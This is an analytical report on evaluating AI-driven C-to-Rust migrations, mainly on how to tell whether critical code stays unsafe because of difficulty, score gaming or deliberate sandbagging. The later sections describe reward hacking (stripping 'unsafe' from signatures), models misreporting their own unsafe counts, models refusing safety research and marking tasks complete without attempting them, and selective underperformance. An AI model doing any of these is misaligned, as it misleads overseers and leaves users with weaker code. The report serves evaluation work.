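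ENCRUST contains a similar search for another purpose. It traces calls from the program's signal handlers, which the operating system can run at almost any moment, and flags each global variable they can reach. The model needs this information because some of Rust's safe replacements for global variables are not safe in a signal handler. The same search would compute the reachability measure if it started from input-handling functions and looked for unsafe operations instead of global variables. However, the tool that ENCRUST's agent uses to check its progress counts the remaining unsafe blocks, unsafe functions and raw pointers.

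### Hard functions that a pipeline leaves unconverted

A translator can produce a skewed result even if nobody intends it to. ENCRUST, for instance, gives its model, GPT-4o, five attempts at each function. An attempt fails if the program does not compile or a test fails, and the model receives the error before the next attempt. After the fifth failure, ENCRUST restores C2Rust's unsafe version of the function and moves on to the next one.

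A fixed number of attempts filters out the hard functions. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all five fail with probability (1 − *p*)⁵. Take a program with 80 easy functions, where *p* is 0.6, and 20 hard ones, where *p* is 0.1:

| | Easy functions | Hard functions |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 80 | 20 |
| Chance that one attempt succeeds | 60% | 10% |
| Chance that all five fail | 1% | 59% |
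| Expected number left unsafe | 0.8 | 11.8 |

The pipeline converts about 87 per cent of the functions, and nearly all the failures are among the hard ones. Real attempts are not independent, because the model either uses earlier errors to correct its next attempt or repeats the same mistake, but failures should still be concentrated in the hard functions. If those functions are the parsers, the remaining unsafe code is in the critical code.

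In a second phase, an agent that can edit the whole program returns to the functions that failed, with up to 40 steps for each. After five compiler errors in a row, ENCRUST gives it a hint, which may be to try a simpler type, to undo its changes, or to keep the function unsafe and explain why in a comment. If the agent runs out of steps, ENCRUST restores the version from before the task.

On the seven GNU utilities from the C2SaferRust evaluation, 999 of 1,097 functions passed in the first phase and another 59 in the second, for a final rate of 96.4 per cent. The rate for the eight libraries was 95.09 per cent. With the same model, C2SaferRust reached 66.0 per cent on the utilities and 56.07 per cent on the libraries.

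These rates measure whether the new code compiles, not whether it is safe. Across all 15 programs, unsafe lines fell by only 37.8 per cent. The utilities still had 25,724 unsafe lines at the end, about half as many as in C2Rust's output, but only 39 of their functions had failed. If all those lines were in the failed functions, those functions would average about 660 unsafe lines each, compared with fewer than 50 in C2Rust's version. Most of the remaining unsafe lines must therefore be in functions that passed.

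Sim and colleagues acknowledge that a new function with a safe signature may still contain unsafe code, and that once ENCRUST has removed its wrapper, the second phase re-examines the function only for one of the listed kinds of task, such as replacing a global variable. A list of failed functions would therefore locate only part of the remaining unsafe code.

Sim and colleagues break down their results by program and by kind of task, but not by how difficult each function is. The closest substitute is their second-phase results for functions that had already failed five times. The agent completed 174 of these 263 tasks (66 per cent). Each success took 23.7 steps on average, more than for any other kind of task. The other 89 functions stayed as they were. Sim and colleagues do not describe what these functions do, so they could be parsers or obscure formatting code. ENCRUST must already keep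 a list of them to create the tasks. Publishing that list, with each function's length and whether untrusted input reaches it, would take little extra work.

The figures for individual programs show how uneven the conversion was:

| Program | What it does | Functions that pass | Fall in unsafe lines | Fall in raw-pointer dereferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `urlparser` | splits web addresses into parts | 91% | 2% | 28% |
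| `tulipindicators` | calculates financial indicators | 92% | 19% | 62% |
| `snudown` | converts Markdown text to HTML | 94% | 76% | 66% |
| `bzip2` | compresses files | 94% | 80% | 89% |
| `optipng` | shrinks PNG images | 97% | 25% | 61% |
| `lil` | interprets a small scripting language | 97% | 44% | 47% |
| `pwd` | prints the current directory | 99% | 72% | 83% |

`urlparser`, which a developer might well use on untrusted input, improved the least. Sim and colleagues attribute the modest gains in `urlparser` and `lil` to those programs' heavy use of pointers to pointers and callbacks. `bzip2` and `snudown` also process files and text that may be untrusted, yet they improved more than most, so the data do not show that code exposed to attackers is always converted last. However, the combined figure of 37.8 per cent includes a parser where almost nothing changed.

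Some of the unsafe code that ENCRUST left in `urlparser` was probably avoidable. C2SaferRust, using the same model, left 1,039 unsafe lines and 36 dereferences, compared with ENCRUST's 1,591 and 64.

Tests can add to the skew, because a pipeline that reverts every change that fails a test will revert more changes in well-tested code. If developers have tested the parser thoroughly and the utility code hardly at all, the parser will keep more of its original unsafe code.

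Some systems, including EvoC2Rust, another model-based translator, leave out functions they cannot translate. Sim and colleagues inserted C2Rust's unsafe version of each function missing from EvoC2Rust's output before counting unsafe code. Without this correction, each omission would have improved EvoC2Rust's score.

A pipeline can also use human help, as Reboot does when its agent declares a task infeasible or gets stuck in a loop. Wang and colleagues had to intervene between one and 11 times per interpreter, for about five minutes each time. Each translation took 28 to 90 hours and cost $460 to $1,780, so Reboot also puts in far more effort than five attempts per function would take.

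Developers sometimes concentrate unsafe code on purpose and say why. Prossimo's *Porting C to Rust for a Fast and Safe AV1 Media Decoder* describes rav1d, a Rust port of a C video decoding library. The parsers for the video format are now memory-safe. For speed, the port keeps the original assembly routines for low-level decoding, which still process data from untrusted files.

### Migrations that start with critical code

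A project can also convert its critical code first, in which case the total amount of remaining unsafe code understates the benefit. Google did this by hand in the modem firmware of its Pixel 10 phone, according to Help Net Security's *Google makes it harder to exploit Pixel 10 modem firmware* (2026). The firmware has to read DNS messages, which come from outside the phone, and now does so with an existing Rust library that Google adapted.

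The Rust code takes up about 371 kilobytes in firmware of tens of megabytes, so it is at most a few per cent of the total. Google's engineers say that most of the firmware is still memory-unsafe and may contain other critical vulnerabilities. Replacing the DNS parser would barely change a project-wide percentage, even though the parser was a risky part of the firmware and the new one rules out a class of bugs there. The new parser passes its results back to C functions, which store or use them, so a reachability count would have to extend into that C code.

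The best-documented AI-assisted case is a parser from the Linux kernel. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification rewrote the kernel's parser for USB camera descriptors, which list the video formats a camera offers. The original code had a buffer overflow in 2008 and an out-of-bounds write in 2024, which attackers used to help unlock phones. The team used language models at every step of the rewrite.

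The parser reads the descriptor twice. In simplified form:

```c
n = count_frames(desc);                  /* first pass: count */
frames = malloc(n * sizeof(*frames));
parse_frames(desc, frames);              /* second pass: fill the array */
```

The 2024 flaw was that if the second pass accepted an entry that the first pass had not counted, it wrote past the end of the array. The team copied the C code byte for byte and kept both passes and the exact allocation. Testing the parser with an oversized buffer would have been easier, but it would have prevented the flaw from occurring, so the test could not have detected it.

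The team then wrote the Rust version and gave both versions the same fuzzed inputs. After one correction, their outputs matched in all 54,019 runs, which covered 93 per cent of the branches between pieces of code. To check that the set-up could catch the flaw, the team put the mismatch between the two passes back into both versions. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its buffer and the Rust version stopped.

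The fuzzing also led the team to a fault in both versions. Both calculate the size of a video frame by multiplying its width, height and bits per pixel in a 32-bit integer, which can overflow. For example, a 16,384 by 16,384 frame with 16 bits per pixel gives exactly 2³², which wraps to zero. The fuzzer first reported a difference between the versions in this calculation because the team had compiled the C without an option that the kernel uses. Once the team added the option, both versions gave the same wrong result. The fault can make the driver fail, but it does not corrupt memory, because later code takes its limits from the memory actually allocated. The kernel's developers are reviewing patches to the C code.

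For the memory flaw, the team went beyond testing and used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the first pass never counts fewer entries than the second pass writes. An early version of this claim was false because a running total could overflow, and an AI prover found a counterexample. The team has not finished proving that the parser never stops on a well-formed descriptor.

Klaus describes the new parser as idiomatic safe Rust but gives no count of unsafe operations. The parser keeps a C interface, so some unsafe code has to remain at that boundary. For this component, the proof and the restored flaw are better evidence than a count would be. The rest of the driver is still C, and the rewrite is a demonstration that the kernel has not adopted.

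Google's giflib project also began with exposed code, since an image library decodes files that may come from anyone. Google says it rewrote the library to mitigate memory-safety vulnerabilities. InfoQ's summary lists compatibility with the old library and protection against zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that have no fix yet) among the results, but gives no figure for residual unsafe code. Such a figure would be more informative for giflib than for a large application, because most of the library works on image contents and little utility code would dilute the count. Google also used differential fuzzing, which tests whether the old and new versions behave alike but does not measure how much unsafe code is left.

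Canonical's project with the University of Bristol is at an earlier stage. *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026), Canonical's own account, argues that Rust is especially useful for software at security boundaries. The two test cases, AppArmor and snap-confine, are both software of this kind. Snap-confine sets up the restrictions on an application before it starts.

ETN reports that Canonical sees the unsafe code left by rule-based translators as part of the problem, and that its planned system will try to locate and repair any translation that fails its checks. IlSoftware.it's *Canonical vuole convertire il codice C in Rust senza riscriverlo da zero* adds that Canonical aims to keep unsafe code to a minimum and has not committed to replacing either program. There are no results yet, so it is not known what the system will do with a function it cannot repair. In snap-confine,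 such a function would matter more if it handled the arguments and environment variables of the user who starts the application than if it only printed an error message.

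## Telling deliberate underperformance from difficulty

Suppose a model converts 75 per cent of a program's ordinary functions to safe Rust but only 45 per cent of its critical ones. The critical functions may have been harder to convert, or the model may have concentrated on the functions that raised its score most. It may also have been able to convert more of the critical functions and deliberately not done so, which would be selective underperformance. Evaluators can use comparisons to narrow down these explanations, but each comparison relies on an assumption that may be false, and many programs have too few critical functions for a clear answer.

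### What each explanation predicts

Difficulty is the least surprising explanation, since parsers are full of pointer arithmetic and pipelines tend to leave hard functions unconverted. If difficulty is the only cause, equally hard functions with no security role should be left unconverted just as often.

The way a model is scored could also lead it to leave unsafe code. Suppose the score is the share of functions without unsafe code, and one parser takes as much work as ten formatting functions. A model with a limited budget can raise its score ten times as much by converting the formatting functions, so it may leave a parser that it could have converted. A more extreme form is reward hacking, where the model cheats to raise its score. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which measures such cheating with coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification,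 so a model can pass every test only by breaking a rule. In a migration, a model could cheat by deleting `unsafe` from a function's signature and leaving the body unchanged. If the score is the cause, a different score should change which functions the model converts.

If the model withheld effort, its results depend on the purpose it infers for the code. Training could cause this without any plan by the model, by leaving it with an association between certain subjects and poor work. The same code should then convert better when the model does not recognise what the code is for.

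The table shows what an evaluator should see if only one cause is at work.

| Comparison | Harder code | Optimised score | Withheld effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical functions against equally hard ordinary ones | No gap | No gap, if the score treats them alike | Critical functions do worse |
| The same functions given to other models or skilled people | They struggle too | They succeed if their score rewards it | They succeed |
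| The same code with its security role disguised | No change | No change | The model converts more |
| A request for the critical function alone | It still fails | It succeeds | It still fails |

The last column holds only if the model does not recognise the comparison as a test and behave better as a result. Real cases may have more than one cause.

A count of residual unsafe code can't distinguish between the three explanations because they can all produce the same count. A parser left with 200 unsafe operations scores 200 whether the model failed to convert it, skipped it to improve its score, or deliberately underperformed. Weighting the operations by their exposure to untrusted input shows that the parser matters, but not why it is still unsafe.

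In some tests, a low score can reveal that the test-taker is holding back. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains the principle, which psychologists use to detect feigned impairment. Someone who guesses on questions with four options will get about 25 per cent right, so someone who reliably scores 5 per cent must know the answers and be avoiding them. Code conversion has no such chance level, because random guessing would almost never produce a working function. The principle can also fail on multiple-choice tests, because small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer.

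### Matching critical functions with equally hard ones

The most direct comparison pairs each critical function with an ordinary one that should be equally hard to convert. The evaluator might match them on length, pointer operations in C2Rust's version, calls to the C library, use of global variables and test coverage. They should choose the pairs before seeing the AI's translation, to avoid favoring pairs that show a gap.

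This comparison assumes that the chosen features capture everything that makes a function hard to convert. Suppose the model converts 30 of 40 ordinary functions and 18 of the 40 critical ones matched to them. If 16 of the critical functions had an unmeasured feature that made conversion impossible, a model that treated all functions alike would convert about 75 per cent of the other 24, which is 18. Unmeasured difficulty could therefore explain the whole gap.

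Pointer counts are an imperfect guide to difficulty because they measure how hard it is to keep the C design. *Translating C To Rust* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from `fmt`, a program that formats text. One function moves two pointers through the same line of text and modifies the line through one of them. No translation can keep that structure and turn both pointers into safe references. But when a translator stores the line as a Rust string, one pointer disappears and the function becomes simple. Two functions with the same number of pointers can therefore differ greatly in difficulty, depending on whether such a redesign exists.

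There may also be no suitable match. If the program's only parser is the critical one, the program may have no other function with the same mix of lengths, offsets and nested structures. The evaluator could take a parser from another project, but then the two functions would also differ in their surrounding code.

### Giving the functions to other models

If several other models convert a function that one model left unsafe, the function is unlikely to be beyond current models. The evaluator has to run every model in the same pipeline, because the pipeline can affect the result more than the model does. On the interpreter c4, for example, SpeC2Rust removed every raw-pointer dereference and C2SaferRust removed almost none, although both used GPT-5.4. Testing the same model in a second pipeline can also help, because success there is direct evidence of what the model can do.

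The comparison assumes that the other models don't share the behaviour under investigation. If all of them learned from similar data to treat security code with caution, they might all leave it unconverted, and the code would look hard to convert. A stronger model's success also doesn't show that a weaker one underperformed deliberately.

With results from many models, an evaluator can estimate difficulty from the results themselves. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, do this with a method from educational testing. It gives each test-taker an ability θ and each test item a difficulty *b*, and estimates both from the answers:

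```
P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))
```

The number *a* describes how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model of ability 1 has an 88 per cent chance of passing an item of difficulty −1 and a 27 per cent chance of passing one of difficulty 2. A model that fails many easy items but passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of results, even if its total score is ordinary.

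Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted such models to answers from up to 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They then instructed some language models to be as cautious as possible on selected questions only. The method flagged at least 80 per cent of these runs, at a threshold that also flags 10 per cent of ordinary models. If five models in 100 underperformed selectively, it would flag about four of them along with nine or ten of the other 95, so most of its flags would be false. An evaluator could still use the flags to decide which models to examine first.

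None of the eight benchmarks involved coding. For a migration, each item would be a function, and the evaluator would need many models' translations of the same functions. A team migrating a single program is unlikely to have these translations, but the organisers of a large benchmark could collect them.

### What people could convert in 2024

Translations by skilled people provide a baseline that, at least in principle, doesn't depend on how models behave. In April 2024, Li and colleagues ran a study in which students on a computer security course each translated one of eight C programs into Rust. The programs had 322 to 536 lines and included six command-line utilities, the compression library shoco and `urlparser`. The students had little experience of Rust, were given 20 days and were not allowed to use the `unsafe` keyword. Of the 73 students, 33 let the researchers study their work.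 They produced 31 final translations that compiled, none of which contained unsafe code.

Li and colleagues also ran four automatic tools on the eight programs. The rule-based tools, Laertes and Crown, usually produced code that compiled, but at most about 2 per cent of its lines were safe. Flourine, which used GPT-4, and VERT, which used Claude 3.5, produced mostly safe code, but neither produced a complete program that compiled.

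The study shows that safe versions of these programs were possible, so the task did not require the unsafe code in the tools' output. For example, five students wrote versions of `urlparser` without unsafe code, while ENCRUST later removed hardly any unsafe lines from what appears to be the same library.

The students' translations are weaker evidence of how hard the programs are to convert correctly. When Li and colleagues fuzzed them, none of the 31 behaved exactly like the original, and 27 differed from it on more than half of the generated tests. Some differences were improvements, such as stopping where the C would have corrupted memory, but all 31 also contained logical differences. A model that had to match the C exactly might keep the unsafe code rather than use a version like the students'.

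When people working separately on the same program fail the same tests, the code itself is probably hard to translate. Nearly all the translations of shoco failed the same 38 per cent or so of its tests, and those of the utility `test` failed the same 50 per cent. Li and colleagues looked into some of the tests that every translation failed and often found corner cases of C library calls that are tedious to reproduce in Rust.

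The baseline is not independent of language models, because 31 of the 33 participants tried using one. Twenty found the generated code error-prone and hard to debug, while 14 said models helped indirectly, for example by explaining the C code or suggesting Rust types. The students who consented may also have been more successful than those who did not.

The 2024 tools are out of date, so the gap between people and tools in this study no longer describes current models. Unlike a typical pipeline, the students had to avoid `unsafe` completely for a graded project, and they had weeks to do it. To use people as a baseline for a suspicious result today, an evaluator would need to give them the same functions, rules and tests as the model.

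### Disguising what the code is for

An evaluator can also give the model the same code twice and hide its security role once. For example, the same function body might appear under each of these signatures:

```c
int check_password(const char *given, const char *stored, size_t n);
int compare_labels(const char *a, const char *b, size_t n);
```

The evaluator would also have to change the comments, file names and project description. The code's structure stays the same, so differences in difficulty between functions do not matter. If the model converts `compare_labels` to safe Rust much more often than `check_password`, the name or description is affecting its work.

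*A.S.E 2.0* (2026) uses half of this design. It removes a region of code from a real project with a known vulnerability and has a model write the missing code, without mentioning that the task concerns security. It then builds the program, runs its tests and tries an exploit. A result can fail to build, fail a test, pass the tests but remain exploitable, or pass the tests and resist the exploit. Running the same tasks again and telling the model that they concern security would complete the comparison. *A.S.E 2.0* runs each task three times per setting and cautions that differences may be partly noise.

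The disguise works only if it keeps all the information the model needs for the job. For example, a model that recognises a password check may keep the C loop to avoid a timing leak, but it may write `a == b` if the disguise presents the two values as labels. The disguised version would then look better converted, even though the model was more careful with the original.

Wording can affect the security of a model's code even when the model isn't deliberately underperforming. *The Language of Security* (2026) removes clauses, phrases and modifiers from prompts and measures how the security of code from open models changes. It cites earlier work in which adding explicit security requirements to a prompt reduced insecure code. Disguising a critical function removes similar cues, so the evaluator should rename ordinary functions too. If renaming raises the conversion rate by 15 percentage points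 for critical functions and 14 for ordinary ones, the change has little to do with security.

The disguise can also fail because the model recognises the original code. It may recognise a famous OpenSSL function however many names the evaluator changes. Finding no difference would then show only that the model responded to the same code the same way twice.

### Asking for the critical function alone

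A model translating a whole program can raise its score by focusing on easy functions. Asking for the critical function alone removes that option, so a model that skipped the function to raise its score should now convert it.

This comparison assumes that only the incentive has changed. But the model can now spend its whole budget on one function, which may be enough to solve a hard problem it had tried and failed to solve before. Evaluators can control for this by limiting the model to the effort it spent on that function the first time, if the pipeline recorded it. They can also request some matched ordinary functions one at a time. If those improve by the same amount, the extra attention is enough to explain the improvement.

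Giving the model one function in isolation can also make the task harder. The safe version of a parser may depend on changing a structure that the rest of the program uses, and a model that can edit only one function cannot make that change. If the model fails, the evaluator therefore cannot tell whether it withheld effort or the task was too hard. The evaluator could instead repeat the whole migration with a score that gives the critical functions more weight. The model would still have access to the whole program, and a large improvement would suggest that the old score caused the earlier poor result.

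### How many functions a comparison needs

Even a good match leaves the possibility that the gap arose by chance. A standard test divides the difference between the two conversion rates by the variation that chance would produce:

```
z = (p₁ − p₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )
```

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of functions, and *p* is the rate for both groups together. If the model converts 30 of 40 ordinary functions and 18 of 40 critical ones, the rates are 0.75 and 0.45, and the combined rate is 0.6:

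```
z = 0.30 / √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/40 + 1/40)) = 0.30 / 0.110 ≈ 2.7
```

By convention, a value above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. If the true rates were equal, a gap large enough to give a value of 2.7 or more, in either direction, would arise about six times in 1,000.

Now suppose that the program has only ten critical functions. The model converts four of them and seven of the ten matched ones, so the gap is still 30 percentage points:

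```
z = 0.30 / √(0.55 × 0.45 × (1/10 + 1/10)) = 0.30 / 0.222 ≈ 1.35
```

Chance alone would produce a gap of this size about 18 times in 100. This doesn't show that the model treated the two groups alike, because if the true rates were 75 and 45 per cent, a study with ten functions in each group would get a significant result only about a quarter of the time. It would need about 41 functions in each group to get one 80 per cent of the time.

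Pairing the functions calls for a slightly different calculation. McNemar's test counts only the pairs in which the model converted one function and not the other:

```
z = (b − c) / √(b + c)
```

Here *b* is the number of pairs in which the model converted only the ordinary function, and *c* is the number in which it converted only the critical function. In the larger example, *b* − *c* is always 12, but *z* ranges from 2.1 to 3.5 depending on how the results are paired. With ten pairs, *z* lies between 1.0 and 1.7, so no pairing would give a significant result.

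Matching more ordinary functions to the critical ones helps only a little. If the evaluator found 40 good matches for the ten critical functions and the model converted 28 of them, *z* would rise to about 1.8. The program fixes the number of critical functions, so this comparison may never give a clear answer for a project with few of them.

Both calculations also assume that the functions, or pairs, are independent. Functions in one parser often share a structure, and if the model fails to convert it, it fails on all of them. If forty functions fall into ten groups, and the functions within each group always succeed or fail together, they provide about as much information as ten independent functions.

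Repeated runs don't solve the problem for matched functions, because any hidden difficulty is present in every run. They are more useful with a disguise, where the code stays the same and the evaluator tests whether the name changes the result. Twenty runs of each version could show a clear effect for one function, although the effect might not extend to others.

### Models' own counts of unsafe code

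Another option is to ask the model what it left unconverted, which might seem easier. *LLM4C2Rust* (Bedell, Siavash and Moin, 2026) compared three models' counts of unsafe constructs in their own translations with counts from a script and the Rust compiler. Each model translated seven GNU utilities and then revised the results using extracts from Rust's documentation. The table gives some of the counts of raw-pointer dereferences before and after the revision.

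| Model and program | Model's own count | Measured count |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, `tail` | 25 → 3 | 34 → 1 |
| GPT-4o, `split` | 18 → 2 | 12 → 0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, `split` | 8 → 1 | 0 → 0 |
| o3-mini, `head` | 16 → 5 | 0 → 7 |
| o3-mini, `tail` | 29 → 14 | 3 → 14 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo usually got the direction of change right but not the numbers. o3-mini reported large reductions for `head` and `tail`, but the measured count rose.

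The measured counts are also doubtful. Bedell and colleagues took them from compiler error codes, and the main code reports an unsafe operation outside an unsafe context. This method misses dereferences inside unsafe blocks, which are legal and produce no error. Bedell and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe lines may hide such operations, and they count those lines separately. GPT-4-Turbo's first version of `split` had 114 unsafe lines, so the model's own count of eight dereferences may well be closer to the truth than the measured zero.

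The study therefore shows that the two kinds of count disagree, but it does not always show which one is wrong. Some of the models' counts were too high and others were too low, which looks more like poor counting than an attempt to conceal unsafe code. An evaluator should count the unsafe code independently and not treat a mistaken report as evidence of intent.

A declaration in the code is also unreliable unless someone compiles the code. The o3-mini model often added `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]` to programs that still contained unsafe blocks. Someone who only searched the source for that line could conclude that the program was safe.

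### Evidence that models underperform selectively

No published experiment appears to have tested selective underperformance in C-to-Rust migration. The nearest evidence comes from other coding tasks and from general tests of sandbagging, the usual term for a model hiding what it can do.

The experiment closest to the disguise comparison is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike, a security company, gave 50 coding tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 under 121 different descriptions of who the code was for. It ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 responses. It then used another language model to judge how vulnerable the code was. On a sample of 85 responses, this judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy, measured against a human's judgments.

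CrowdStrike found that 19 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's responses were vulnerable when the prompt had no added description, and 27.2 per cent when it said that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. The location was irrelevant to the tasks, so it should not have affected the code. CrowdStrike also reports that the code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Falun Gong or Uyghurs, and that the model openly refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases.

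If each rate comes from 250 responses, the difference gives a *z* of about 2.2. That would be modest evidence on its own, because about six of 120 comparisons with the baseline would pass the usual threshold by chance. The overall pattern is more convincing, since the effects CrowdStrike highlights involve subjects it had some reason to suspect in advance.

The experiment suggests that a model's code can get worse because of a cue unrelated to the task, but it doesn't show that the model meant to write worse code. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause. It considers deliberate training to produce insecure code unlikely and suggests that training on political content may have created negative associations by accident.

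*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows how hard it is to identify a model that is deliberately underperforming. One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks, and a second team had to find them. After 160 hours of work, the second team had judged only one of the five correctly and had wrongly flagged all three honest models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it judged two correctly.

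One of the two sandbagging models underperformed only on computer security challenges, which makes it the closest parallel to a translator that neglects critical code. The auditors suspected this model at first but were less confident by the end. The results come from two models trained to underperform and one team of auditors, so they do not give a detection rate for ordinary models.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, looked for the behaviour in GPT-5 and three versions of Claude, none of which had been trained to show it. The models acted as coding assistants on simulated AI research, including research they might have had reason to resist. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic judge flagged a few cases, but every flagged case that people reviewed was a false alarm, mainly because the model had given a reasonable justification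 for a poor choice. The researchers caution that such a test could miss a model that sabotages work only when it is confident it won't be caught.

Two of the Claude models often refused to help with safety research, and when working alone they frequently marked a task as complete without attempting it. A model migrating code could likewise mark a function as converted without trying to convert it. The evaluator could check for this in a log of the model's actions, rather than inferring it from conversion rates.

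Deliberate underperformance may be harder in coding than in question answering. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models stated an intention to underperform on code generation but still produced correct code, and suggests that having to write code that runs makes underperforming harder. This effect may be weaker in a migration, because a model can leave a function in unsafe Rust and the program will still compile and pass its tests.

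*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that in well-known sandbagging experiments, researchers told the model to give wrong answers or gave it a reason to. In one, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it answered more than half of the questions correctly. Such experiments show that a model can underperform deliberately, but they give little evidence of how often it would do so during ordinary work.

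### Checking the critical code whatever the cause

Some evaluators may reasonably decide they don't need to know why the critical code is still unsafe. An unconverted parser is dangerous whatever the reason, and someone has to rewrite or review it. Evaluators can test it with known attacks, examine the soundness of its safe functions or ask for a proof.

In Li and colleagues' study, the C versions of shoco and `urlparser` contained three known memory-safety vulnerabilities. Every student translation removed the ones that applied to it, while the output of Laertes and Crown still contained two of the three. Such a check can be informative even without a theory of why the tools left those two in place.

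Taylor and colleagues' results also support this view, because they found underperformance easier to correct than to detect. Training on a single correct example of a task restored full performance in both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved honest models too, so it is a poor test of intent, but that side effect is welcome if the aim is better code. They recommend such training as a short-term precaution. However, their sandbagging models may have been unusually easy to correct, and nobody appears to have tried the method on C-to-Rust migration.

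However, a direct check covers only the code someone has identified as critical and the faults someone looks for. If the model held back deliberately, the evaluator also has reason to doubt the model's tests, its `SAFETY` comments and its work on other programs, whereas there is no such reason if the code was simply hard. If the score was the cause, the developers can change it before the next migration.

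For a program with ten critical functions, checking them directly is the better use of effort, since a matched comparison would probably be inconclusive. The comparison becomes more useful when one model translates many programs, as in Bradley and Sastry's proposal to move 100 million lines of code. Checking all the critical code directly would then take a lot of work, and there would be enough critical functions for the comparison to reveal a consistent gap.
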